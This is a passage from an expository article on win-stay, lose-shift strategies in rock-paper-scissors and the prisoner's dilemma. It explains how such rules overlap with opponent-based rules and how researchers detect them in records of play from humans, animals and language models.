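| Scissors | Paper | Win | Scissors | Stay |
| Rock | Rock | Tie | Paper | Upgrade |
| Paper | Paper | Tie | Scissors | Upgrade |
| Scissors | Scissors | Tie | Rock | Upgrade |
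| Rock | Paper | Loss | Scissors | Downgrade |
| Paper | Scissors | Loss | Rock | Downgrade |
| Scissors | Rock | Loss | Paper | Downgrade |

The arithmetic covers the other opponent-based rules as well. Let m be the player's last move, n the opponent's, and r = m − n. Then r is 1 after a win, 0 after a tie and −1 after a loss. A player who always plays the move k places above the opponent's last move plays

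n + k = m + (k − r),

which is a step of k − r from the player's own last move. For the best reply, k = 1, so the steps after a win, a tie and a loss are 0, 1 and 2, and adding 2 is the same as subtracting 1. For a player who copies the opponent, which means playing what would have tied, k = 0. The steps are then −1, 0 and 1, or downgrade, stay and upgrade.

| Rule | After a win | After a tie | After a loss |
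|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat own last move | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Upgrade own last move | Upgrade | Upgrade | Upgrade |
| Downgrade own last move | Downgrade | Downgrade | Downgrade |
| Play the best reply to the opponent's last move | Stay | Upgrade | Downgrade |
| Copy the opponent's last move | Downgrade | Stay | Upgrade |
| Play what the opponent's last move beats | Upgrade | Downgrade | Stay |

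A strict rule assigns one of the three steps to each of the three results, so there are 27 such rules. Three depend only on the player's own last move, three depend only on the opponent's, and the other 21 depend on both.

Dyson calls this overlap behavioral isomorphism, meaning that differently described strategies lead to the same behavior, and treats the best reply to the opponent's last move as equivalent to the standard form of WSLS. But a strict WSLS player can shift in either of two directions after a loss and do any of three things after a tie, and only one of these six versions always plays the best reply.

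The other versions of win-stay, lose-shift can still resemble always playing the best reply to the opponent's last move. Suppose a player stays after every win, shifts in a random direction after every tie or loss, and gets the three results equally often. This player makes the best reply after every win and after half of the ties and losses, which is two thirds of the time. Someone choosing at random would make it one third of the time.

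Wang and colleagues' search also shows that one set of probabilities can be described in two ways. They tried 2.4 billion random sets of the six probabilities, each in a group of six players who all used the same set, with a win worth more than twice as much as a tie. They describe the set in the first table as an extension of WSLS. It could equally be called an imperfect best reply to the last move, because it plays that reply 99.5 per cent of the time after a win, 79 per cent after a tie and 99 per cent after a loss.

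Two other sets earned practically the same amount, although one nearly always stays and the other downgrades at least 80 per cent of the time after every result. Earnings alone therefore cannot distinguish the three sets.

### Other names for the same steps

The literature has many names for these steps and rules.

| Term | Other names |
|---|---|
| Stay | Repeat, 0 |
| Upgrade | Up, +, ascending, right-shift, one-ahead, counter-clockwise |
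| Downgrade | Down, −, descending, left-shift, clockwise |
| Best reply to the last move | Other-upgrade, Cournot best response, myopic best reply |
| Copy the opponent's last move | Other-repeat, other-stay, one-back, Cournot's second-best response |
| Play what the opponent's last move beats | Other-downgrade, Cournot's worst response |

"Clockwise" is risky because its meaning depends on how someone has drawn the three moves. In Wang and colleagues' diagram, rock to scissors is clockwise, but swapping any two moves in the drawing would make it counterclockwise.

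"Up" and "down" can also be relative to either player's last move. *Model Overview*, a description of simulated players, uses them for self-transitions and for opponent-transitions, which are steps from the opponent's last move to the player's next one. If a player's rock loses to paper, going up from the player's own move means playing paper next, while going up from the opponent's move means playing scissors.

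Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, had people play against a computer that usually downgraded. They correctly define downgrading as a shift to the move that would have lost to the previous one, but their example, rock to paper, is an upgrade.

The translation table helps to identify the slip. An opponent who downgrades will next play the move that its last move beats, and the best reply to that is the last move itself. A player should therefore copy the opponent's last move, which means downgrading after a win, staying after a tie and upgrading after a loss. Sundvall and Dyson list exactly these steps as the best strategy, so the definition is right and the slip is in the example. They also write "lose-downgrade" at one point where their list has lose-upgrade.

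### A habit or a belief?

A player who regularly downgrades after losing may be following a habit that has nothing to do with the opponent, or may believe that the opponent will repeat the winning move. For example, a player who has just lost with rock to paper and expects paper again should play scissors, which is a downgrade. Both explanations predict the same move after every loss, so the label "lose-downgrade" is not evidence for either. The same is true of language models, whose moves Zheng and colleagues sort into the same three steps.

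A player who always expects the opponent to repeat their last move should also stay after wins and upgrade after ties, so someone who downgrades after losses but plays at random after ties must be doing something else at least some of the time. More generally, a player who reacts only to the opponent's last move and treats rock, paper and scissors alike must stay after wins exactly as often as they upgrade after ties and downgrade after losses. Similar equalities link the other probabilities and reduce the six free numbers to two.

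A record of play can therefore count against the belief much more easily than it can confirm it, because three separate habits, one for each result, could produce the same frequencies.

Dyson shows that more elaborate reasoning can also be impossible to detect from the moves. Suppose a player whose paper has just beaten rock plans to repeat paper, but then expects the opponent to predict this and play scissors, and so switches to rock. Rock was the opponent's last move, so the player appears to be copying it. Each extra round of second-guessing shifts the planned move two steps along the cycle of rock, paper, scissors, so after three rounds the player is back at the original plan.

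A player who always downgrades may also be thinking about the opponent. If the player has just played rock and expects the opponent to answer with paper, the best move is scissors.

Simplicity is one possible basis for choosing between the descriptions. Dyson points out that a rule based on the opponent's last move needs only three instructions, such as "if the opponent played rock, play paper". A rule based on results needs nine, one for each combination of the player's own move and the result, and the player has to remember both. Using the words stay, upgrade and downgrade reduces the nine instructions to three, but it also reduces the opponent-based rule to one.

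A rule's brevity is weak evidence that a player follows it. Dyson notes that a rule based only on the opponent's move ignores the player's own rewards, although people and animals rely on rewards in foraging, gambling and investing. Dyson also cites evidence that people who use win-stay, lose-shift in a guessing task tend to have lower working memory, which is surprising if the rule demands more of it.

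*Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016) suggests an even simpler explanation, which is that people may have tended to answer scissors with rock. In the experiment, 31 people played 225 rounds against a computer that chose at random. Staying was most common after rock and after wins, upgrading after scissors and after ties, and downgrading after paper and after losses. Staying after a win with rock, upgrading after a tie with scissors and downgrading after a loss with paper all mean playing rock after the computer has played scissors.

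That tendency could be misleading. Against a random opponent, a player who always plays rock after the opponent's scissors and otherwise chooses at random would stay after 70 per cent of wins, upgrade after 48 per cent of ties and downgrade after 48 per cent of losses. In the outcome table, this would look like a noisy form of WSLS, although the player reacts only to the opponent's scissors. Dyson and colleagues inferred their rule from the highest averages and did not test it separately, so the rule is only a suggestion.

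### What could separate the explanations?

Dyson proposes using the equivalence in experiments. An experimenter could tell people in one block of rounds that a computer opponent reacts to their last move, and in another block that it reacts to its own last move and result. The opponent would behave the same way in both blocks, so any difference in how people played would come from the description.

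In the published referee reports on Dyson's article, one reviewer wondered whether players could change the complexity of their strategy without changing the strategy, and asked, "But how would the experimenter know?" Dyson responded by adding examples like the one above. Such examples would show how people react to what they believe about an opponent, but not which rule those people are using.

A different game could separate the rules more directly. Suppose players choose a number from 1 to 5, and a number wins only against the one just below it, with 1 beating 5 and all other pairs tying. A player who ties with 3 may have faced 1, 3 or 5, and the best replies to these are 2, 4 and 1. Someone replying to the opponent's last move would therefore choose a different number in each case, while someone reacting only to their own number and the result would treat all three cases the same.

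In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the computer randomly paired the six people in each group every round, so a player had only a one-in-five chance of meeting the same opponent again. When a win was worth at least 2, players were still more likely to downgrade after a loss than to stay or upgrade. Because opponents changed so often, expecting a particular opponent to repeat a move is a poor explanation for this. Players may still have been predicting the group's behavior, since the groups' favorite moves tended to cycle from rock to paper to scissors, and one opponent's move might be a clue to the next opponent's.

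Researchers can also ask players what they are thinking. Sundvall and Dyson asked people every ninth round how confident they were of winning, and after each block asked them to describe how the opponent played. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* sorts similar descriptions by whether the opponent seemed to base its next move on its own last move or on the player's. Such answers show which patterns people noticed, but not how they chose their own moves.

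Asking players to predict the opponent's next move before they choose their own would be a closer test. A player who downgrades after losses because they believe the opponent will repeat should predict a repeat. But the question itself might make people think about the opponent. Zheng and colleagues asked language models to explain each move, but these explanations may not describe what produced the moves.

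Statistical methods can help when two rules overlap only partly. *Formalizing Opponent Modeling with the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game* (Brockbank and Vul, 2021) measures how well each kind of pattern predicts a player's moves, then subtracts whatever simpler patterns already predict. If a player always plays the best reply to the opponent's last move, this method attributes all of the predictability to the opponent-based rule and none to the outcome-based one. It would give the same result for a player who was really following the outcome-based rule, because the moves are identical.

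Play against many different opponents helps researchers tell beliefs from fixed habits, because a belief about an opponent should change as evidence builds up. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used records of games in which a person or a language model played 300 rounds against one of 15 programmed opponents. They used an automated system called AlphaEvolve to write and revise short programs that predicted the players' next moves. The best simple programs for people and for the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro learned the value of moves and kept a model of the opponent. The researchers caution, however, that a program chosen for its predictions may not match the process that produced the moves.

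## How is a rule detected in a record of play?

The simplest way to look for a rule in a record of play is to count what the player does after each result. Other methods estimate the probabilities of a memory-one strategy, compare the record with a list of named strategies, or test a fixed rule against a model of learning. These methods give more specific answers but need more data or stronger assumptions.

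### Counting the steps after each result

Suppose a player's record has 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, which gives 99 steps from one move to the next. The table sorts these invented steps by the result of the previous round. The numbers in brackets are the counts we would expect if that result didn't affect the next move.

| Last result | Stay | Upgrade | Downgrade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
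| Win | 18 (12) | 7 (10) | 8 (11) | 33 |
| Tie | 10 (12) | 13 (10) | 10 (11) | 33 |
| Loss | 8 (12) | 10 (10) | 15 (11) | 33 |
| Total | 36 | 30 | 33 | 99 |

The player stayed in 36 of the 99 steps, and a third of the steps followed a win, so the expected number of stays after wins is 12. The chi-square test of independence squares each gap between an observed and an expected count, divides it by the expected count and adds up the nine results. Stays after wins contribute (18 − 12)²/12 = 3. The three rows contribute 4.72, 1.32 and 2.79, for a total of 8.83.

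If the player's steps were unrelated to the results, a table of this size would give a total above 9.49 only 5 per cent of the time. The total here is 8.83, so the test does not reject independence, although the player stayed after 55 per cent of wins and only 24 per cent of losses. The record is too short for the test to detect this pattern reliably. A player whose true tendencies matched this table exactly would miss the threshold in about a third of 99-step records. Twice as many steps in the same proportions would double the total to 17.66, and chance would produce a total at least that high in only about one record in 700.

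Zhang and colleagues ran this test separately on each of 90 people who had played 100 rounds in pairs. They rejected independence for 36 people and concluded that the other 54 did not base their moves on results. The conclusion about the 54 is doubtful, because the test can easily miss a moderate tendency in only 100 rounds.

The 36 positive results are more secure. If nobody had reacted to results, 90 tests at the 5 per cent level would still have produced an average of 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 positives, and almost certainly at least one. Reporting only the two or three clearest cases out of 90 would therefore not show that anyone reacted. But 36 is eight times the number expected by chance. Even if all 54 negatives came from people who ignored results, there would be about 57 such people in all, and only about three of the 36 positives would be false, though the test can't identify which ones.

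A positive test also doesn't show what the rule is. A player who shifts after wins and stays after losses can get the same total as one who does the opposite, so the researcher has to look at the individual cells. (Zhang and colleagues used cluster analysis to sort their players.)

Shift rates are easy to misread without a base rate. The player in the table shifted after 76 per cent of losses, but someone choosing at random would shift two thirds of the time, because two of the three moves differ from the last one. A better comparison is with the player's own shift rate, which was 64 per cent across all steps and 45 per cent after wins. Base rates vary between people and games. The students in Wang and colleagues' experiment were more likely to repeat a move than to shift in either direction, especially when a win was worth only slightly more than a tie.

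A preference for one move can also look like win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). Suppose a player ignores past rounds and plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, against an opponent who always plays scissors. The player wins only with rock and loses only with paper, and so stays after half of the wins but only a quarter of the losses. With enough rounds, the chi-square test will reject independence. Comparing wins with rock to losses with rock would avoid the problem, but that is impossible here because this player never loses with rock.

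One way to check estimated probabilities is to use them to predict something else in the data. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the groups' favorite moves went through a full cycle of rock, paper and scissors every 32 to 56 rounds on average, depending on the payoffs, or 0.018 to 0.031 cycles per round. A model using the measured probabilities of staying, upgrading and downgrading after each result predicted 0.017 to 0.035 cycles per round. A model in which players looked only at their own last move predicted almost no cycling. This is good evidence that the players' moves depended on results or on something closely tied to them, such as the opponent's last move.

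### Estimating the four cooperation probabilities

In the prisoner's dilemma, a researcher can estimate a player's memory-one strategy by counting how often each of the four outcomes occurred and how often the player cooperated in the round after each one. The next table shows these counts for an invented record of 200 rounds.

| Last round (own move first) | Times it occurred | Cooperated next | Estimate | WSLS | Tit-for-tat |
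|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 182 | 181 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| CD | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| DC | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| DD | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |

The estimates look much more like WSLS than tit-for-tat, but only 12 of the 199 choices can distinguish the two rules, because their predictions differ only after DC and DD. A record of steady cooperation could not distinguish them, however long it was. WSLS correctly predicts nine of the 12 choices and tit-for-tat the other three. The estimate for DD comes from just four choices, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 19 to 99 per cent.

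Strategies that differ only in how they respond to defection are hard to tell apart when people cooperate a lot. Five of the six strategies considered in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) prescribe cooperation until somebody defects, so only rounds after a defection can distinguish those five. In the experiment, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other, and some could chat with their partner. Without chat, 46.5 per cent of rounds came after a defection in the same game. When people could chat with the AI before each game, cooperation was much higher and the share fell to 15.8 per cent.

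Short games also make rules hard to tell apart. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five language models play ten-round games against copies of themselves. They compared each player's moves with unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit-for-tat and WSLS. If both players cooperate in all ten rounds, their moves fit every rule except unconditional defection. The researchers therefore recorded whether one rule, several or none fit each record exactly, and used a trained classifier when this check was inconclusive. They say their results show which rule a model's play resembles, not which strategy the model uses.

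With some reinforcement learners, researchers can look up the rule instead of estimating it. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained programs that store a value for each move in each situation. A program that remembers one round has a table with four rows, one for each outcome of that round, and two columns, one for each move. After training, it always picks the move with the higher value in the row for the last outcome, so the table shows its complete memory-one strategy.

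Even this does not always settle how to describe the program. Some of the trained programs had a rule that cooperates except after mutual defection. Against a cooperative opponent, such a program defects only if it starts from mutual defection, so Kasberger and colleagues grouped the programs that started elsewhere with unconditional cooperators. That makes sense for describing the games these programs played, but the two rules would lead to different moves after a forced round of mutual defection.

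### Comparing players with a list of strategies

One person's record is often too short to identify a rule, but many records together may show how common each rule is. In 2011, the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced a method for this, now called the strategy frequency estimation method. The researcher lists candidate strategies and assumes that every player uses one of them but makes the wrong move with a small probability γ (gamma).

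Suppose player i made n moves and strategy k would have prescribed m of them, given what had happened up to that point. The probability of the player's moves under that strategy is then

**Pᵢ(k) = (1 − γ)ᵐ γⁿ⁻ᵐ.**

Nobody knows which strategy the player used, so the method weights each of these probabilities by πₖ, the share of the population that uses strategy k. It then finds the shares and the error rate that make all the players' records most probable together, by maximizing

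**Σᵢ ln( Σₖ πₖ Pᵢ(k) ).**

For example, suppose that WSLS matches nine of a player's ten moves and tit-for-tat matches seven, and that the error rate is 10 per cent. The probability of the moves is 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.0387 under WSLS and 0.9⁷ × 0.1³ = 0.00048 under tit-for-tat, a ratio of 81 to 1. If the two strategies are equally common, the player almost certainly uses WSLS. If nine in ten players use tit-for-tat and the rest use WSLS, the odds in favour of WSLS fall to 81 × 1/9 = 9 to 1. The other players' records therefore affect how the method classifies this player.

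Anwar and Georgalos used the method with unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit-for-tat, WSLS, grim (which defects permanently after any defection) and a strategy that punishes a defection for two rounds. The estimated share of people using WSLS was 4.8 per cent without chat and 21.2 per cent when people could chat with the AI before every round. The larger figure has a standard error of 13.7 points, so the true share could be zero. Each person made only 30 choices, and few of those followed a defection.

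A strategy's estimated share also depends on how the opponents play. In Anwar and Georgalos's estimates for the AI partner, tit-for-tat accounted for 90 per cent of play without chat but only 47 per cent with chat before each game, while grim rose from 7.5 to 43 per cent. They attribute the change to the people rather than to the model becoming less forgiving. People defected much less when they could chat, which gave the AI fewer occasions to reveal how it responds to defection.

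If a player's true strategy is not on the list of candidates, the method cannot show that it is missing. It assigns the player to the closest strategies on the list and counts the remaining differences as errors.

Suppose, for instance, that everyone in a population uses WSLS and makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, but the list of candidate rules contains only unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection and tit-for-tat. After one player defects by mistake, both players defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Unconditional cooperation fails to predict three of these moves, the mistake and the two defections that follow. Tit-for-tat fails to predict four, the mistake, the same player's second defection and both players' return to cooperation. With long records, the method would therefore classify the whole population as unconditional cooperators, with a low error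 rate of about 3 per cent, even though every player punishes defection.

A high error rate may mean that the assigned strategy does not describe the player well. Without chat, Anwar and Georgalos estimated that people departed from their assigned strategy in 16.5 per cent of choices, compared with 3 per cent for the AI. People may have been more careless, or they may have changed strategies between games or used rules that were not on the list. Adding strategies to the list helps only up to a point, because a short record is not enough to distinguish many similar strategies. Anwar and Georgalos tried several lists and kept the one that fit best after a penalty for complexity.

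The same method works for rock-paper-scissors. Dvorak, whose software Anwar and Georgalos used, applies it to Wang and colleagues' data with two candidate strategies: following the Nash equilibrium and imitating the last choice. WSLS is not a candidate, so the estimated shares can't show how many players used it.

### A fixed rule or a learner?

These methods describe which moves follow which events, but they do not show whether a player who stays after winning is applying a rule or has learned to expect more wins from that move. Psychologists try to distinguish the two explanations by fitting a model of each to the same choices and comparing how well the models predict those choices.

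The usual WSLS model has two free probabilities, one of staying after a win and one of shifting after a loss. A reinforcement-learning model instead keeps a running value for each option. After each choice it updates the value of the chosen option:

**new value = old value + α × (reward − old value).**

The learning rate α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1, the value changes slowly and reflects many past rewards, while at α = 1 it equals the latest reward. The model usually chooses the option with the highest value, but sometimes explores the others. A common version chooses each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power β (beta) × value, so a higher β means less exploration.

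Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) can be impossible to tell apart from a model that learns the value of each option. *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* describes a learner that tries to predict which of two outcomes will come next. If only the latest outcome affects its choices, it gives that outcome a value of 1 and the other a value of 0. If it also never explores, it repeats every correct prediction and changes every wrong one, just as WSLS does.

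With some exploration, say β = 2, the learner chooses the higher-valued option 88 per cent of the time. It therefore stays after 88 per cent of wins and shifts after 88 per cent of losses. A WSLS model with both probabilities set to 0.88 gives every sequence of choices the same probability as the learner does, so no amount of data can distinguish the two.

A statistical comparison may still favor one model. The Akaike information criterion, a common measure of fit, adds 2 points for each free parameter, and lower scores are better. The WSLS model has two parameters and this learner has only β, so if both fit the choices equally well, the learner scores 2 points lower. That difference comes only from the number of parameters, so it is not evidence of learning.

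The match is less exact when players see only the result of the option they chose, as they do in most gambling tasks. A learner with α = 1 still stores the last reward from the other option. If it has just lost with option A and also lost the last time it chose option B, the two values are equal and don't favor shifting.

A learner with α below 1 becomes more likely to stay with each win in a run. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 3, a win is worth 1 and both options start with a value of 0.5. One win raises the chosen option's value to 0.75 and the probability of staying to 68 per cent. A second win raises them to 0.875 and 75 per cent. A strict WSLS player, or a learner with α = 1, would be no more likely to stay after the second win than after the first.

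*The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission* applies this test to rats choosing between two feeders. The rats stayed more often after two wins in a row at the same feeder than after wins in general, which counts against a fixed win-stay rule and fits gradual learning. But the researchers judged the rats' lose-shift behavior to be inconsistent with reinforcement learning, partly because it faded so quickly after a loss. Win-stay and lose-shift may therefore come from different processes, even in the same animal.

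#### What counts as WSLS in a model

A two-probability WSLS model can fit a player who does the opposite of WSLS, staying after only 20 per cent of wins and shifting after only 20 per cent of losses. The model in *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions* is even more flexible. It keeps a running count of how often a player repeats a move or changes it in each direction after wins, ties and losses, and gives older rounds less weight. It would predict a consistent win-shift, lose-stay player just as well as a consistent WSLS player. A good fit shows that the last result helps to predict the next move, but the estimated probabilities are needed to tell whether the player stays after wins.

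Definitions of a win also differ. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* counts an outcome as a win if it is at least as good as the previous one. If a prisoner's dilemma player gets 5 and then 3, the 3 is a loss under that definition, although the standard rule treats both payoffs as wins.

Some people also tend to repeat their last choice whatever happened, which psychologists call perseveration. WSLS models allow for this, and so do reinforcement-learning models in which the values of unchosen options fade. Worthy, Pang and Byrne (2013) point out in *Decomposing the roles of perseveration and expected value representation* that other reinforcement-learning models do not. If a WSLS model fits a player's choices better than one of these, the reason may be perseveration rather than a reaction to wins.

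A rule-based model can also include learning. Worthy and Maddox (2014), in *A Comparison Model of Reinforcement-Learning and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift Decision-Making Processes*, added learning equations from 1950 to their WSLS model to improve its fit and make it more psychologically plausible. In models of this type, the player still reacts to the last result, but the probabilities of staying after a win and shifting after a loss change from trial to trial with experience.

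#### Testing the comparison on simulated players

Before trusting a comparison between two models, researchers can test it on simulated records, where they know which model produced each one. They simulate many players with each model, fit both models to every record, and count how often the model that produced a record fits it best.

Psychologists did this for the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks with different gains and losses. Among 41 students who each drew 100 cards, a WSLS model fit best for 20 and a reinforcement-learning model with fading values for 17. The researchers then simulated 1,000 players with each model, using the parameter values they had estimated for the students. The comparison identified the right model 88 per cent of the time for each. At that rate, four or five of the 37 students are probably misclassified, too few to explain the roughly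 even split. This assumes, however, that every student used one of the two processes. Either model could also give a good fit to a student who used a third.

Simulation can also show that a model only appears to fit. *Fruit bats adjust their decision-making process according to environmental dynamics* reports that WSLS and reinforcement learning predicted bats' choices about equally well. But choices simulated from the fitted WSLS model succeeded 52 per cent of the time in both a stable and a changing environment, while the real bats succeeded 61 per cent of the time in the stable environment and 44 per cent in the changing one.

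A model can pass the first test and fail the second because ordinary fitting gives it the animal's actual history before every prediction. In a simulation, each choice depends on the model's own earlier choices, so small errors can add up.

*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) tests language models on this kind of inference problem. A model sees a record of rock-paper-scissors between two players with hidden strategies. It has to infer the strategies, estimate how often each player chooses each move where that applies, and in some tests continue the game in a way that fits its answer. Continuing the game is a useful test because a model might name the right rule without being able to apply it.

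### Averages that hide or create a pattern

Averaging over players with different habits can hide a real pattern. If half of a group stays after 50 per cent of wins and 20 per cent of losses, and the other half does the reverse, the group as a whole stays after 35 per cent of both. The average shows no reaction to results even though every player reacts to them. Zhang and colleagues found people with each tendency in the same experiment. Han and colleagues found a similar problem with language models, whose cooperation often changed in opposite directions when the researchers multiplied all the payoffs by the same number, so the average across models described none of them.

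Combining players can also create a pattern that none of them has. Suppose two people each play 100 rounds and neither reacts to results.

| | Stays after wins | Stays after losses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player A** | 30 of 50 (60%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| **Player B** | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| **Both together** | 32 of 60 (53%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

The combined figures look like win-stay, lose-shift only because player A both stays more and wins more than player B. Calculating the rates separately for each player avoids this, but leaves less data for each estimate.

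### Streaks in short records

The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed in 2018 that averaging separate estimates from short records can introduce a bias. Suppose many people each toss a fair coin three times and work out the proportion of their heads that were followed by another head. A head on the last toss doesn't count because nothing follows it.

| Tosses | Heads followed by a head | Proportion |
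|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 1 of 2 | ½ |
| HTH | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| THT | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| TTH | None to count | |
| TTT | None to count | |

The six proportions average 5/12, or about 42 per cent, although the chance of a head is always one half. Pooling the counts gives 4 of 8, which is correct. The average is too low because it weights HHH and THH equally, even though HHH contains twice as many heads followed by heads.

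The bias shrinks as records get longer. The average is about 44.5 per cent for ten tosses and 49.5 per cent for 100. The bias is larger for longer streaks. After three heads in a row, the average is about 46 per cent even with 100 tosses.

The bias affects measures that use a player's own earlier choices to select which later choices to count, such as how often someone upgrades after having just upgraded. It also affects the four cooperation probabilities, because each depends on the player's own last move. If a player chooses each move by coin toss in a ten-round game against an unconditional cooperator, the estimates will average about 44.5 per cent cooperation after CC and 55.5 per cent after DC. The player will seem slightly inclined to change moves, and slightly closer to tit-for-tat than to WSLS.

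Simple rates of staying after a win in rock-paper-scissors do not have this bias if the opponent chooses at random, because the opponent's choices then determine which rounds are wins, regardless of whether the player tends to stay. The bias can return if the opponent reacts to the player, because earlier stays may then affect who wins later rounds.

The test for learning in rats looks at what happened after a win, a stay and another win, so it selects choices by an earlier stay. The bias can't explain why the rats stayed more after such a sequence, because it would make staying look less common than it is.

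Adding up the counts from all players removes the bias but brings back the problem of mixing different people. A researcher can instead shuffle each player's choices many times and recalculate the measure after each shuffle. The shuffled records keep the original length and number of each choice, so they show the values the measure would take if order did not matter.

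## Do people follow win-stay, lose-shift?

In rock-paper-scissors, people on average repeat a move more often after a win than after a loss, but the difference is modest and many players don't show it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, estimates of the share of people who use win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) range from zero to 70 per cent. The experiments differ in their opponents, payoffs and length, and in how the researchers classified the players.

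### Playing in groups of six

Wang and colleagues divided 360 students at Zhejiang University in China into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with new random pairs every round, and after each round the players saw both moves and their own payoff. A loss earned 0 points, a tie earned 1, and a win earned 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. Players received cash in proportion to their points.

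In one group with a win payoff of 1.1, all six players settled on rock after 72 rounds and stayed there. Each then earned 1 per round from ties, while random play would have earned them 0.7. The researchers left this group out of their analysis.

In the other 59 groups, players chose rock 36 per cent of the time, paper 33 per cent and scissors 32 per cent, which is close to equilibrium play. Their transitions were less even. After a win, they were considerably more likely to stay than to upgrade or downgrade. After a loss, downgrading was the most common step wherever a win was worth at least 2. Zhou adds that players repeated a move most often after a win, less often after a tie and least often after a loss.

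This is a weak form of WSLS, and it earned the players little or nothing. When a win paid 9 points, for example, they averaged about 0.01 points per round more than the equilibrium payoff of 3.33, with a standard error of 0.02.

### Why the groups cycled

The groups' slow cycle from rock to paper to scissors closely matches the prediction of Wang and colleagues' conditional response model. At a win payoff of 2, the groups completed 0.027 cycles per round on average, compared with a predicted 0.026.

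The model gives every player the same six measured probabilities. A group of six can divide itself among the three moves in 28 ways. The model uses the possible pairings, their outcomes and the players' next moves to calculate the probability of going from any division to any other. These probabilities determine the average speed and direction of the cycle. The researchers did not adjust any of the measured probabilities to fit the cycle.

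A simpler example shows where the cycle comes from. Suppose players in a large group stay after 60 per cent of wins, 40 per cent of ties and 20 per cent of losses, and are equally likely to upgrade or downgrade when they shift. Suppose also that, by chance, 40 per cent of them have just played rock.

| Move | Share this round | Win | Tie | Lose | Stay | Share next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
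| Rock | 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% | 34.0% |
| Paper | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 42% | 33.9% |
| Scissors | 30% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 38% | 32.1% |

Paper and scissors start out equally common. Because rock is more common than either, people who played paper win more often and tend to keep it, while people who played scissors lose more often and tend to drop it. Paper therefore becomes more common than scissors in the next round, and one round later it is the most common move. The imbalance shrinks as it shifts from rock to paper to scissors, but in a group of six, chance keeps creating new imbalances, which all tend to shift in the same order.

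A difference between how often people stay after wins and after losses is enough to produce the cycle, even though nobody in this example has any particular tendency to go from rock to paper. Wang and colleagues checked this by making upgrades and downgrades equally likely in their model while keeping the measured stay rates. The predicted speed at a payoff of 2 fell from 0.026 to 0.017, so the difference in staying accounts for about two thirds of the predicted cycle.

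The model also predicts that each player will use the three moves equally often in the long run, because the rule treats the moves alike and any surplus of rock is followed by a surplus of paper and then of scissors. These players would therefore seem to have found the equilibrium if we only counted their moves, even though their moves depended on the last result.

The cycling was irregular. Over the full 300 rounds, 48 groups cycled in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction. The model also uses average responses, so its success does not show that each player responded that way. Two players who react strongly to results and four who ignore them could produce much the same cycle as six who react weakly.

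### Against a computer that chooses at random

A player in one of these groups may stay after a win out of habit, or because the group's behavior makes the same move a good choice again. Testing people against an opponent that chooses at random rules out the second explanation, because every rule then earns the same on average. Any lasting pattern is therefore likely to be a habit people already had before the game.

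Dyson and colleagues used such an opponent in the experiment with 31 students and 225 rounds. They told the students that the computer would play in a certain way and asked them to beat it, so the students were looking for a pattern that did not exist. They played for course credit, with no points or money at stake.

The students' preference for staying after a win was not significant. After a loss, they were significantly more likely to shift than to stay. After a tie, they were significantly more likely to upgrade than to stay. They also tended to continue in the same direction, so that someone who had just upgraded was likely to upgrade again. (The bias in short records works in the opposite direction.)

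Dyson and colleagues concluded that bad outcomes make people more predictable than good ones. If so, "lose-shift" describes people better than "win-stay". One possible reason is that a loss feels about twice as bad as a gain of the same size feels good. Forder and Dyson (2016) tested this in *Behavioural and neural modulation of win-stay but not lose-shift strategies* by changing the number of points at stake. The 36 participants again played against a computer that chose randomly, with 150 rounds under each of three scoring systems.

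| Scoring | Win | Tie | Loss | Stayed after a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1 | 0 | −1 | 35.9% |
| Wins count double | +2 | 0 | −1 | 48.4% |
| Losses count double | +1 | 0 | −2 | 43.0% |

Participants stayed after a win significantly more often when wins counted double than at baseline. They also stayed after a win more often when losses counted double, but that increase was not significant. Across all three scoring systems, they stayed after only 21.5 per cent of losses and split their shifts almost equally between upgrades and downgrades. The scoring made no detectable difference to what they did after losing, although doubling the loss should have made them shift more if people shift because a loss hurts more than a win pleases.

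People also took longer to choose after a win, typically about 0.7 seconds compared with 0.5 to 0.6 after a loss or a tie. In electrical recordings from the scalp, two brain signals related to feedback varied with the scoring after wins but not after losses or ties. Forder and Dyson concluded that WSLS involves more than one mechanism, because staying after a win is a relatively slow and controlled decision while shifting after a loss is fast and automatic.

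There is good evidence that incentives affect win-stay and lose-shift differently. This agrees with the study of rats at two feeders, in which the two also seemed to come from different processes. The evidence for a link to deliberate thought is weaker, since people may be slower after a win simply because they pause to enjoy it.

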